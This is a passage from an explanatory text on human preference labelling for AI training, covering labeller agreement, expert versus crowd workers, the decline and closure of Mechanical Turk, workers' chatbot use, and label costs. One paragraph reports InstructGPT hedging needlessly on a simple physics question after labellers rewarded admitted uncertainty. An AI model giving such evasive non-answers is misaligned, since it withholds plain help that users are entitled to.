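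Agreement was low in both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues measured it with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and found 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. In 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, labellers preferred opposite answers and at least one of them felt strongly. In 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of MultiPref pairs, each answer had at least one labeller who strongly preferred it.

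NVIDIA's original HelpSteer2 release left out about 2,000 pairs on which labellers disagreed most. Removing such pairs raises the reported agreement without making any remaining label more accurate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adds coding, science and multilingual prompts. It again has three to five people label each pair, then averages the three scores closest together and rounds the result. Suppose five people give scores of −2, −2, −1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The final label is −2, a clear preference for the first answer, even though two of the five clearly preferred the second. The average of all five scores is −0.2, nearly a tie.

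### Experts and crowd workers on the same items

*ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the MultiPref dataset, reports that each pair has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers. (It counts 227 labellers in all, not 189.) Despite the graduate labellers, MultiPref has a lower kappa than HelpSteer2, whose workers only had to speak fluent English and live in the United States.

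The two datasets differ in other ways, though. MultiPref includes prompts that invite harmful answers, and its labellers compared answers directly, whereas HelpSteer2's labellers scored each answer separately. A kappa pooled over all four labels also can't show whether the two experts agreed with each other more often than the two crowd workers did.

Studies of other labelling tasks compare crowd workers with experts more directly. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers recruited through Prolific judged TikTok comments for hate speech, and an expert then relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of these comments, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Individual crowd workers agreed less with one another (a kappa of 0.47) than with the expert (0.65).

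We would expect this if the expert and the crowd were looking for the same thing and the expert made fewer mistakes. If hateful and harmless comments were equally common and errors were independent, these kappas would imply that crowd workers were right about 84% of the time and the expert 97%. One expert label would then be worth about two crowd labels under the price rule. This estimate is rough and based on a single expert, but it suggests that a few crowd votes can replace an expert on this task if they are cheap enough.

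The crowd did worse in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers text-coding tasks from 14 research papers. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle any number of labellers. Agreement with the human coders averaged 0.199 for crowd workers and 0.329 for language models. However, the crowd workers tended to find the same texts ambiguous as the coders did, so they were probably not clicking at random.

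Expertise seems to matter more when a task depends on specialist concepts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examines replies to people who describe their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw it as validating or understanding. Because one such worker is enough for a conversation to count, the error rate for individual workers could be much lower. If three workers judged each conversation independently, a 20% chance of each making this mistake would produce about this result. But the workers' written explanations showed that they understood the categories differently from the experts. In one example, four workers chose four different descriptions of the same reply: validating, encouraging the person to say more, showing understanding, and dismissive.

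Experts add less when the task is to judge which summary of a Reddit post is better, since any careful reader can compare the summary with the post. They are more useful for a question about number theory, because most crowd workers can't check the answer. Ouyang and colleagues generally told InstructGPT labellers to skip items that needed expertise they lacked. This avoids bad labels, but specialised questions then get fewer labels unless someone hires specialists.

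### Why labellers disagree

Two labellers can disagree because one was careless, the instructions were unclear, the answers were about equally good, or the labellers have different tastes. These causes need different remedies, and using experts mainly helps with the first two.

Labellers agree much less often when two answers are close in quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by the post's author, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates imply score gaps of about 2.1 and 1.2 respectively, assuming every pair within a group has the same gap. Agreement can therefore fall as a policy improves and its answers become more alike, even if the labellers are as careful as before. Labellers can record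 some of these close cases as ties if the scale allows it, and about 26% of the labels in MultiPref are ties.

Discussion can remove some disagreement. When researchers at OpenAI discussed the summaries, their agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that one reader had often missed something or weighed the criteria differently, although colleagues may also give way to each other.

Written instructions alone may not produce consistent labels. All 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered the survey said it was clear what they were supposed to do, yet the group disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs. Lambert notes that buyers often throw out much of the first batches of a labelling contract while they work out their goals and methods with the vendor.

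User prompts can also be unclear. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer introduces itself as a robust, scalable server, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Two labellers may both read carefully and still prefer different answers. A developer could settle such cases with a rule, but only after someone notices that one is needed.

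Zhang and colleagues read samples of pairs on which labellers had disagreed and sorted them into ten categories to find out how often each cause of disagreement occurs. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can fall into several categories.

| Apparent reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
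| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes or made-up facts in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model says it can do | 4% | 4% |

Length was the most common reason for disagreement in both datasets. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long while the other was 53. Labellers as a group tend to favour longer answers, but individuals differ on how much detail they want.

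Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not labellers' mistakes. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they inferred the reasons by reading the pairs afterwards. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a researcher could find a reasonable explanation for a disagreement even if one labeller had misclicked. Sorting the pairs on which everyone agreed into the same categories would show how often these differences occur without a disagreement. Showing labellers the same pair again a month later would also help, since people are more likely to repeat a preference than a misclick. The samples were also small. With 100 pairs, a share of 24% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

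Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, go further and cite this work as evidence that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation error. But the table's error category covers mistakes in the models' answers, which labellers may have missed or judged more or less harshly. It doesn't measure how often labellers were careless.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Labellers can also agree with one another and be wrong, particularly about facts. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that side-by-side comparison tends to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers. Zhang and colleagues note that a person's view of whether an answer is correct almost perfectly matches their view of its overall quality. So if a confident tone makes a false answer seem correct, it will probably raise the overall rating too.

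One HelpSteer2 prompt asks about an algorithm for finding a generator of a group in modular arithmetic. An answer begins with "Yes" and proposes the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers rather than finding generators. A labeller who knows no number theory can judge the answer by little except how it sounds. If that labeller wrongly accepts it, four more like them would probably do the same, so it makes sense here to pay for an expert or give workers time and tools to check the claims.

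Instructions can push labellers in the opposite direction. OpenAI told InstructGPT labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed possibilities, including knocking the pumpkin over.

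### Whether low agreement means bad labels

Low agreement can be a warning. In the 2019 study, it showed that the workers and researchers had different ideas of a good summary. But a model trained on labels with modest agreement can still be good. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed on 27% of pairs, and most comparisons had only one label. Even so, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85% of the time over those of GPT-3, which was the same size.

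Removing the least reliable labels doesn't necessarily help. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out workers who agreed less often with the others, and the reward model didn't improve. Labels that workers marked as low-confidence were less useful than the rest, but including them still improved the reward model. This makes sense because a label that is right 65% of the time still carries some information. The researchers had already dismissed the worst performers, so the result doesn't apply to an unfiltered crowd.

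Adding votes makes labels more consistent, but this doesn't show that the outvoted labellers were wrong. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. A simple model of random mistakes predicts almost exactly this. In this model, if any two people agree 72% of the time, each is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three is then right 92% of the time and agrees with a researcher on 78% of pairs.

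The same calculation works if nobody makes mistakes and 83% of careful readers prefer one answer in each pair, so the rise from 72% to 77% is not evidence that the minority was careless.

An average agreement rate also doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, no reward model could predict more than 72.6% of individual labels. If every pair split about 84–16, a perfect model could predict about 84%. OpenAI's reward models reached 72.4%, which could be close to the maximum or more than 11 points below it. A developer would need several labels on each pair to tell which.

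Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models did not learn which pairs of answers divide people. A model that had learned this would give the two answers in a divided pair similar scores. When the researchers used the score gap to tell a strongly divided MultiPref pair from one on which people agreed, they identified the divided pair only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual label instead of the majority choice didn't help.

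They then trained a model to predict both an average score and a spread for each answer. It identified the divided pair 61.5% of the time and predicted which answer people preferred as well as the ordinary model did. Disagreement is therefore at least partly predictable from the text, which wouldn't be true if labellers made mistakes completely at random. But misreadings are also likely to be more common on long or technical answers, so this doesn't prove that the disagreements reflect taste.

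Xu and colleagues use the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement, not mistakes such as misreading the instructions. They argue that developers should preserve this variation for its own sake, even if it doesn't improve the model. They recommend choosing labellers with quotas for different groups, as in a survey, and publishing each person's label. They acknowledge that this costs more and that telling legitimate disagreement from error is still hard in practice.

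A developer may still have to settle on one answer, but individual labels give more ways to choose it. For example, Ouyang and colleagues suggest that developers may want to give more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. That isn't possible if the dataset contains only the majority's choice, or a single label with no information about who gave it.

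## How crowd-worker pools changed over time

Agreement rates describe a group of workers at one moment. A year later, most of the group may be different people, and those who stayed may work differently. The fullest record of such changes comes from Amazon's piece-work marketplace, Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026.

Most of this record comes from psychologists and political scientists who used MTurk to recruit people for surveys and experiments. They tested whether workers read the questions, understood English and answered consistently, but not how often a worker would pick the better of two chat answers. Their findings are better evidence about carelessness in preference labelling than about skill, because someone who doesn't read will do badly at either task, but a careful reader may still be unable to judge a proof.

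### How many workers there were

Amazon advertised more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The Average Laboratory Samples a Population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*, estimated how many a researcher could actually reach. They used capture–recapture analysis, a method ecologists developed for counting animals.

Two large MTurk surveys from spring 2015 show how the method works. The first reached 9,950 workers. The second reached 3,014, of whom 1,839 (61%) had also taken the first. If the second group was a random sample of the pool, the first survey must have reached about 61% of the pool, which therefore contained about 9,950/0.61, or 16,300 workers. This estimate is too low if the same keen workers tend to take every survey, because they inflate the overlap.

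The main analysis, which allowed for workers joining and leaving, covered 33,408 workers who took part in studies by seven laboratories between January 2012 and March 2015. In any three months, the average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers, and all seven together could reach about 11,800. Of the workers, 36% had done tasks for more than one laboratory.

Better pay didn't enlarge the pool. Stewart and colleagues estimated that 8,400 workers were available for the worst-paid quarter of tasks and 6,200 for the best-paid quarter. Batch size made more difference, with about 3,400 workers available for the smallest batches and 11,400 for the largest, probably because the most active workers take new tasks before others can. A company that posts preference comparisons in small batches could therefore keep collecting the preferences of the same few people without realizing it.

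The pool also turned over quickly. About 26% of workers left every three months and new ones replaced them, so half were gone after seven months. At that rate, 30% would remain after a year. Some may have stayed on MTurk and stopped doing psychology studies, but the effect on a buyer is the same. High turnover weakens the case for tiers, because a buyer who has paid to find a good worker may soon lose them.

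### Approval ratings and the Masters qualification

MTurk's own measure of worker quality was the approval rate, the share of a worker's completed tasks that buyers had approved rather than rejected. Researchers commonly admitted only workers with a rate of at least 95% and at least 100 approved tasks. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018) still recommended roughly these settings to improve data substantially.

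But buyers rarely rejected work. CloudResearch, a service that helps academics run studies on MTurk, found that its users had rejected only 0.5% of 40 million tasks, and almost half of the researchers had never rejected one. Checking answers takes time, many ethics boards forbid researchers to withhold pay, and a rejection can punish someone who worked in good faith. According to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026), the platform also automatically approved any work that the buyer hadn't judged within 30 days.

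About 8–12% of survey responses are typically poor. If 10% are poor and buyers reject 0.5% of all responses, they reject at most one poor response in 20. A worker who submitted only poor responses could then keep an approval rate of about 95%, enough to pass the usual filter.

Stricter requirements left few workers to choose from. When CloudResearch looked for US workers with 1,000 completed tasks and a 99% approval rate, it found fewer than 3,500 on the platform. Some of the rejections that lowered approval rates were also undeserved. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), a former full-time MTurk worker and an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, lists mass rejections of completed work and faulty algorithms that suspended accounts among the problems the group dealt with.

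Amazon also awarded a Masters qualification, which half of Anthropic's "select" workers held. According to an earlier version of Amazon's *FAQs*, statistical models scored all workers on their approval rates, time on the platform, variety of tasks and other data, and Amazon gave the qualification to those with the highest scores. Workers couldn't apply, and Amazon could withdraw the qualification if their scores fell. The inflation of approval rates would therefore have made Masters status less informative too. The scores also favored long-serving workers, who had seen more of the tests that researchers use to catch careless people.

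### The fall in quality from 2018

Early studies of MTurk were mostly reassuring. In *Attentive Turkers*, Hauser and Schwarz (2016) found across three online studies that MTurk workers did better than college participants on attention checks, which are questions that people can get right only if they read the instructions.

In the summer of 2018, researchers began to report nonsensical answers from MTurk workers. In *An MTurk Crisis?*, Chmielewski and Kucker (2020) compared four waves of participants recruited before, during and after that summer. During the summer, and to some extent afterwards, more participants failed checks on whether their answers were valid. A widely used personality questionnaire gave less reliable results, and well-established findings failed to replicate. But screening out participants who failed the checks reduced these problems, so the pool still contained many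 usable workers.

Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, found that most of the poor responses came from people outside the United States taking surveys meant for Americans. Many researchers had blamed bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically. The team checked the internet addresses of 24,610 respondents in 37 of their own surveys, all of which had asked for US workers with approval rates of at least 95%. In summer and autumn 2018, about 20% of respondents either had foreign addresses or were using servers that hid their location. The figure had already exceeded 15% in April 2015, before researchers raised the alarm.

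Kennedy and colleagues then surveyed 576 workers in August 2018, using five checks that would be hard to recognise as tests. For example, they asked workers for their year of birth at the start of the survey and their age at the end.

| Group | Workers | Failed at least one check |
|---|---|---|
| US address, no sign of masking | 471 | 2.8% |
| Location hidden | 71 | 23.9% |
| Foreign address, not hidden | 25 | 32.0% |

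The researchers couldn't classify the other nine. The workers with hidden or foreign addresses made up a sixth of the sample but about two-thirds of those who failed a check. Still, most workers with such addresses passed all five checks.

The survey also included an experiment in which workers judged people from short descriptions. When the researchers changed a description, the judgements of workers with hidden or foreign addresses shifted only about 28% as much as other workers' did. Including these workers made the measured effects about 13% smaller. Careless preference labels shrink a reward model's score gaps in much the same way.

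By 2020, somewhat fewer responses came from suspicious or duplicated addresses than in 2018, although the rate was still three to five times that of the cheapest online survey panels. Apparent trolling, in which people give deliberately absurd answers, had become about three times as common.

CloudResearch responded by building a reputation system that didn't depend on rejections. It tracked which workers researchers chose to exclude from future studies, tested workers itself and looked for signs that they were hiding their locations. From 2020 it vetted about 165,000 workers, approving about 100,000 and blocking the rest. To test the list, researchers gave the same survey to about 300 approved workers, 300 blocked workers and 300 who met only the usual requirements of a 95% approval rate and 100 completed tasks. One question asked what people would pay for a soft drink.

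| Measure | Approved | Usual requirements only | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions correct, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Would pay over $20 for a soft drink | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |

The approved workers were clearly more careful than those who met only the usual requirements. A buyer could therefore still find good workers on MTurk, but not by relying on approval rates.

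Webb and Tangney (2022) found far worse data quality in *Too Good to Be True*, judging that only 14 of the 529 respondents (2.6%) to a mental-health survey on MTurk had given valid data. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers*, object that readers took this figure to describe MTurk as a whole. Webb and Tangney had written that they were not assessing all MTurk data, and a single survey can attract an unusual share of bad respondents.

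Kay (2025) reports a test in which 562 MTurk workers rated how well pairs of opposite statements described them, such as "I do not sleep well" and "I sleep soundly". People who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, so the two ratings should correlate negatively. Instead, the correlation for the sleep statements was +0.54, and for two other pairs of opposites it was +0.32 and +0.31.

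The positive correlation suggests that some workers agreed with almost everything while others chose low ratings throughout. These habits bias each worker's answers, whereas random clicking would add noise and bring the correlation to about zero. In preference labelling, the equivalent is a worker who always clicks the first answer. Randomising the order of the answers turns that habit into noise.

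### Workers' use of language models

Workers looked up answers before ChatGPT existed. In the August 2018 survey, Kennedy and colleagues asked four political questions and told people not to search for answers. Workers with hidden locations spent 135 seconds on these questions, while those who appeared to be in the United States spent 30, yet the hidden-location group got slightly fewer right. Chatbots later extended this help to tasks that a search engine can't do.

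Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how many MTurk workers were using chatbots. Around 1 June 2023, they paid 44 workers $1 per summary to condense abstracts from a medical journal to about 100 words. They chose this task because it is laborious for people but easy for a language model.

To detect AI-written summaries, the researchers trained a small language model to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from summaries that MTurk workers had written for a 2019 study and from the original abstracts. The detector correctly classified 99% of examples held back from training. It then gave each of the 46 new summaries a probability of being AI-written. That probability was above 50% for 21 summaries (46%) and above 98% for 15 (33%). The published range of 33–46% comes from these two cut-offs and doesn't include sampling error. With only 46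 summaries, the upper figure alone has a 95% confidence interval of 31–61%.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classified all five as human. This is weak evidence that the detector is accurate, since one that wrongly flagged 30% of human summaries would still get all five right about one time in six. Stronger evidence came from 13 pasted summaries that shared little wording with the original abstract. The detector flagged 10 of them, which suggests that the workers had pasted those from a chatbot.

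A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), recruited people on Prolific, which employed two of the researchers. In early July 2023 the team gave 168 people the same kind of task and estimated, with an improved detector, that about a third had used a language model. Participants copied and pasted in 53% of summaries, compared with 89% on MTurk.

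Later that month, the team randomly assigned 720 more people to nine versions of the task. Some versions asked workers to use their own words or told them outright not to use AI. Some also showed the abstract as an image, which workers couldn't copy, or disabled copying and pasting. The detector estimated the following rates of AI use:

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
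|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with an obstacle cut the rate of AI use by a little over 40%. Politely asking workers to use their own words had almost no effect by itself. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was unreliable. In 31 cases the researchers had strong evidence of AI use, such as text from ChatGPT's web page left in the summary or an impossibly short working time, but only 11 of these workers admitted it.

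The AI-written summaries kept more of the abstract's key terms than the human summaries did (40% compared with 31%), but they resembled one another much more closely. This is a poor trade-off for preference labels, because a buyer who wanted a chatbot's opinion could get it directly for less money.

Neither estimate applies directly to preference labelling. Writing a summary takes several minutes, and a chatbot removes nearly all the work. Choosing between two answers takes one click, while getting a chatbot's opinion would normally mean pasting in the prompt and both answers, which takes longer than guessing. A lazy worker comparing two short poems therefore has little reason to use a chatbot. But if each answer is two pages of technical argument, pasting is much quicker than reading, and a chatbot's choice is more likely than a guess to pass the buyer's checks.

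AI use is also much harder to detect in preference labels than in written summaries, because a click on "A" has no style for a detector to recognise. A buyer can ask for a written reason, record pasting and timing, or check whether a worker's choices match a chatbot's suspiciously often. The last method works best on pairs where the chatbot is known to be wrong, since a careful worker would also agree with the chatbot when it is right.

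The estimates are also from mid-2023, and the tools have improved since. A later version of the follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, notes that ChatGPT could already read images and that new tools could send text to a model without copying and pasting. Both changes make the obstacles the researchers tested less effective. The researchers also expected workers to start using language models for multiple-choice questions, if they weren't already.

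### The closure of Mechanical Turk

In 2018 Amazon tried to reposition MTurk as a source of labels for training AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*. By 2026, AI companies tended to use specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI instead. Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers on 30 July 2026. In late August it posted a banner saying the platform would close on 30 September, then sent users a bulk email on 27 August. Kauffman reports that only a fraction of users saw the banner and that most of the workers she encountered learned the news from one another.

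The closure went ahead as planned, and Amazon now describes MTurk as permanently closed. It no longer offers MTurk workers through two of its other labelling services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI.

Amazon gave no specific reason for closing Mechanical Turk, saying in a banner only that it regularly evaluates its services and had made the decision "following an assessment". The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) mentioned the closure alongside the finding that up to 46% of MTurk workers used AI. That figure is the upper estimate from 46 summaries in 2023. Amazon didn't cite AI use or poor data as a cause, and it didn't disclose how many workers were still active.

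### How a pool can get worse

A pool's accuracy can fall because its best workers leave, even if those who stay are as careful as before. Suppose half the workers are right 85% of the time and half are right 65% of the time, for an average of 75%. If half of the better workers move to another platform and workers from the 65% group replace them, the average falls to 70%. Under the price rule for tiers, each label then carries about a third less information.

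There is some evidence that this happened on MTurk. Krista Pawloski, an organiser with Turkopticon, said the platform had been declining for years as Amazon invested less in it and many workers moved to competitors, The Next Web reported. But her account doesn't show that the workers who left were better than those who stayed. Stewart and colleagues measured how quickly workers left but didn't measure their accuracy.

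Tests also become less useful as workers learn them. PsyPost describes online communities where workers exchanged details of studies and tips for finishing them quickly. Hauser and Schwarz called MTurk workers "a population that learns". This makes their own result harder to interpret, because workers who pass an attention check may be attentive or may just recognise it. Kennedy and colleagues avoided the standard format for this reason. Preference labelling has the same weakness if a vendor keeps reusing the same pairs with known answers. Workers can memorise those pairs and guess on the rest, which raises their measured accuracy while their real accuracy falls.

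Shared and rented accounts undermine any check on a worker's identity or record. Amazon required bank and tax details from US workers, but someone abroad could buy an account from an American or have a relative in the United States open one. The Monkey Cage reported that Venezuelan workers were explaining this in online forums while their country's economy was collapsing. In Kennedy and colleagues' audit, Venezuela accounted for about 18% of the visibly foreign respondents and India for about 12%, though workers who hid their location may have come from elsewhere. In preference labelling, one person could pass a screening test and another do the work, and the buyer would see a single worker whose accuracy had suddenly changed.

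The evidence for fatigue is more indirect. PsyPost reports that some workers treated studies as a full-time job and completed hundreds a week. That workload may well have reduced their attention, but it also gave them practice, and none of the MTurk studies above followed the same workers for long enough to separate the two effects. A buyer could test for fatigue by showing workers comparable pairs at the start and end of a shift.

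Labels can also change because the instructions do. OpenAI, for example, reversed the priorities in its instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT. Combining labels from before and after such a change makes the workers look inconsistent, even if they are as careful as ever. To avoid this, a buyer can record which instructions applied to each label and have workers relabel a sample under the new ones.

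When workers use the same chatbot, they agree more often, which can make the pool look better even if its labels are no more accurate. Suppose each worker picks the better of two responses 70% of the time and makes independent mistakes. Any two workers then agree on 58% of response pairs. If a third of the workers start copying a chatbot that is also right 70% of the time, average agreement across the pool rises to about 63%, while each worker's accuracy stays at 70%.

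### Worse workers or harder pairs

Agreement may fall even if the workers haven't changed, because answers get closer in quality as the model being trained improves. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if one answer scores two points higher than the other, each careful reader chooses it 88% of the time, and two readers agree on 79% of such pairs. If training narrows the gap to one point, those rates fall to 73% and 61%. But agreement would also fall to about 61% if the gap stayed at two points and workers began to reverse about 20% of their choices at random. A buyer can't distinguish these causes from the agreement rate alone.

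If the workers have got worse, the buyer should look for better ones. But if the responses in each pair have become more alike, replacing the workers achieves little. The buyer may instead need more labels on each pair, more specific instructions, or experts who can see differences that other readers miss.

To tell the cases apart, a buyer can set aside some early pairs and mix a few into each new batch. If agreement falls on the new pairs but not on the old ones, the task has become harder. If it falls on both, the workers or their instructions have changed. With 400 old pairs, an agreement rate of 79% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a fall to 61% would be obvious, while a fall of 2 or 3 points could be chance. The old pairs should come from a large reserve, because workers who see the same ones repeatedly will start to recognise them.

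## What labels cost: records from the labelling market

Repeat votes, expert checks and reserves of old pairs all raise the price of human labels. By 2026 a preference label from a person cost at least 100 times as much as one from a language model. The gap narrows once a buyer counts the work needed to make either kind usable.

### The price of one label

In 2023, Lee and colleagues published an estimate of what it costs to have a person or an AI compare two summaries of a Reddit post. They based the human price on the rates of Google Cloud's labelling service, which averaged about $0.11 for every 50 words a worker had to read. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so one comparison cost $0.67. They based the AI price on OpenAI's rates for GPT-4, which were $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. Reading a prompt of 830 tokens and writing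 61 tokens of reasoning cost about $0.029, and running each pair in both orders doubled this to just under $0.06.

These were list prices, not what the researchers paid. They took their human labels from public datasets and generated their AI labels with PaLM 2, a model made by their employer, Google.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that in 2026 a human label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI label costs less than $0.01.

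| Estimate | Labeller | One label | 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Person | $0.67 | $67,000 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Language model | $0.06 | $6,000 |
| Lambert, 2026 | Person | $1 to over $10 | $100,000 to over $1 million |
| Lambert, 2026 | Language model | Under $0.01 | Under $1,000 |

A human label cost about 11 times as much as an AI label in the first estimate and at least 100 times as much in the second. Cheaper models explain part of the difference, but the estimates may also cover different work, since a chat answer can be much longer than a summary of a Reddit post. Lambert gives orders of magnitude and doesn't show how he reached them. His example of an AI labeller is GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

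An AI label also costs more if the model reasons at length. At the 2023 rates, a judge that wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 61 for each ordering of the pair would have cost about $0.29 per pair.

### What the price leaves out

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their figures omit the cost of training workers, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI labeller. For human labels, the largest omission may be the cost of the data that buyers throw away.

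Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes a typical contract worth about $500,000. The vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The buyer discards much of what arrives in the first weeks, while the instructions are still changing, and hopes that the labels will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week.

Suppose such a contract buys 100,000 comparisons at $5 each, or $500,000 in total, in six equal batches. If the buyer discards the first two batches, the remaining 66,667 labels cost $7.50 each. If experts also relabel 5% of the original 100,000 at $20 each, the audit adds $100,000 and raises the cost to $9 per remaining label. Only the $500,000 and the six weeks come from Lambert; the other figures are assumptions. These totals exclude the cost of the buyer's own staff, who write the instructions, answer questions and inspect each batch.

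Delays add to the cost. Preference labels work best when they compare answers from the current model or a closely related one, so they lose value as the model changes. Vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, and buyers have to book mathematics and coding specialists well in advance. A team whose training software isn't ready when the labels arrive may pay for comparisons it can't use. Lambert adds that some vendors didn't deliver what they had agreed until the customer threatened legal or financial action. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

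AI labels have hidden costs too, mostly for the human labels needed to check them. Lee and colleagues compared prompts for their AI labeller on 3,000–4,000 human-labelled examples per task. A developer who had to buy 3,000 such labels at $1 each would spend $3,000, three times the $1,000 cost of having the AI labeller judge 100,000 pairs. Another 400 human labels, enough to estimate a win rate with a standard error of about 2.5 points, would add $400. The total would be about $4,400, compared with $100,000 for human labels on all 100,000 pairs. If human labels cost $10 each, the totals would be $35,000 and $1 million. On these assumptions, AI labels are 20–30 times cheaper than human labels, compared with 100–1,000 times cheaper when the human labels used for checking are left out. The advantage grows with the next dataset because the developer can reuse the prompt.

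People provide some labels for free. Chat products sometimes show users two answers and record which one they choose. Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, collects votes in the same way and sells evaluation services to AI companies. Lambert reports that Arena's annualized revenue reached about $100 million within eight months of launching these services. These voters choose their own prompts and follow no labelling instructions, so a developer can't simply substitute their votes for paid labels.

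### The tiers on sale

Most buyers purchase labels through a vendor. Scale AI runs the platforms Outlier and Remotasks, and Surge AI runs DataAnnotation. Mercor, founded in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, now supplies professionals to AI developers. The Swedish business news site Dagens PS compiles Mercor's published pay rates in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, and Mercor's job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* gives another rate.

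| Worker or task | Hourly pay, according to Mercor |
|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 |
| Average AI trainer across the industry | $31 |
| Generalist with a good degree | $50–60 |
| Lawyer | $60–150 |
| Finance specialist | $60–180 |
| Doctor | $110–250 |
| Average on Mercor | $111 |

Mercor compiled the industry average itself from three job sites. As a recruiter, it has reason to quote high rates, but journalists have confirmed that the advertisements exist. A Wall Street Journal report, which Mint published as *Job seekers find a new source of income*, found Mercor offering up to $250 an hour to dermatologists and up to $150 to poets.

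Hourly rates can give a misleading idea of earnings. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or a little over an hour's work at the company's average rate of $111 an hour. So either most contractors work part-time or intermittently, or the typical rate is well below $111.

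Mercor's payments to workers of $4 million a day come to about $1.46 billion a year. The Turkish news site bianet puts Mercor's gross revenue at roughly $2 billion a year as of June 2026, so by a rough estimate clients pay $1.37 for each dollar that reaches a worker. At that markup, a specialist paid $111 an hour costs the client about $152 an hour, and $10 buys about four minutes of work. A trainer paid $31 an hour costs about $42, and $1 buys nearly a minute and a half, roughly enough time to read a Reddit post and two summaries. The market's hourly rates are therefore consistent with Lambert's range of $1 to over $10 a label.

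Under the price rule for tiers, each label from a $111 specialist must carry about 3.6 times as much information as one from a $31 trainer who labels at the same speed. If the trainer is right 70% of the time, the specialist must be right about 88% of the time. No vendor publishes accuracy by tier in a form that lets buyers check this.

The information vendors do publish is about how they select workers. Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants, according to bianet, but a low acceptance rate may only mean that many unsuitable people applied. According to the generalist advertisement, applicants submit a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a short paid assessment. The assessment is the most likely of these to test the work itself. The AI interviewers analyse how applicants speak, including their pacing and use of "um", but these speech patterns have little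 obvious connection with the ability to judge a legal argument.

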